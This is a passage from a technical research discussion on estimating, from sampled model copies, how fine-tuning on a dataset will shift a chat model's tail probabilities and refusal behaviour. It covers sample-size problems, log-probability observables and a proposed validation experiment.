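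A few copies may also dominate the average. If log P is normally distributed across the copies with a standard deviation of 1, estimating ⟨P⟩ to within 10% takes about 170 independent draws. If the standard deviation is 3, it takes about 810,000. The empty-sample problem can also occur with copies of the model instead of answers. With greedy decoding and a pass/fail judge, nearly every copy may score zero, in which case the estimated response is also zero.

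Using log P as the observable would avoid much of this difficulty, since its average gives every copy equal weight. If log P and ΔL are jointly Gaussian, the average of log P has the same slope as log⟨P⟩. But the two may be only weakly correlated. If their correlation is 0.1, estimating the response to within 10% takes about 10,000 independent draws, and successive SGLD steps are far from independent. The noise may also weaken refusals by itself, so the copies could respond differently from the model the developer plans to fine-tune.

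A researcher could test the approach on a small chat model whose tail probabilities are measurable. They would first measure how much log P varies across the sampled copies, and check whether estimates from stored answers agree with fresh tail samples from a few of those copies. They would then predict the change in log P for about two dozen datasets, using several values of γ and nβ, and fine-tune on each dataset with several random seeds. Finally, they would compare the size and sign of the predicted and measured changes.

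The test should include the one-step forecast, which doesn't require sampling weights. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours to estimate susceptibilities for their 9-billion-weight reward model, so the covariance method would have to be clearly more accurate to justify the extra computation.
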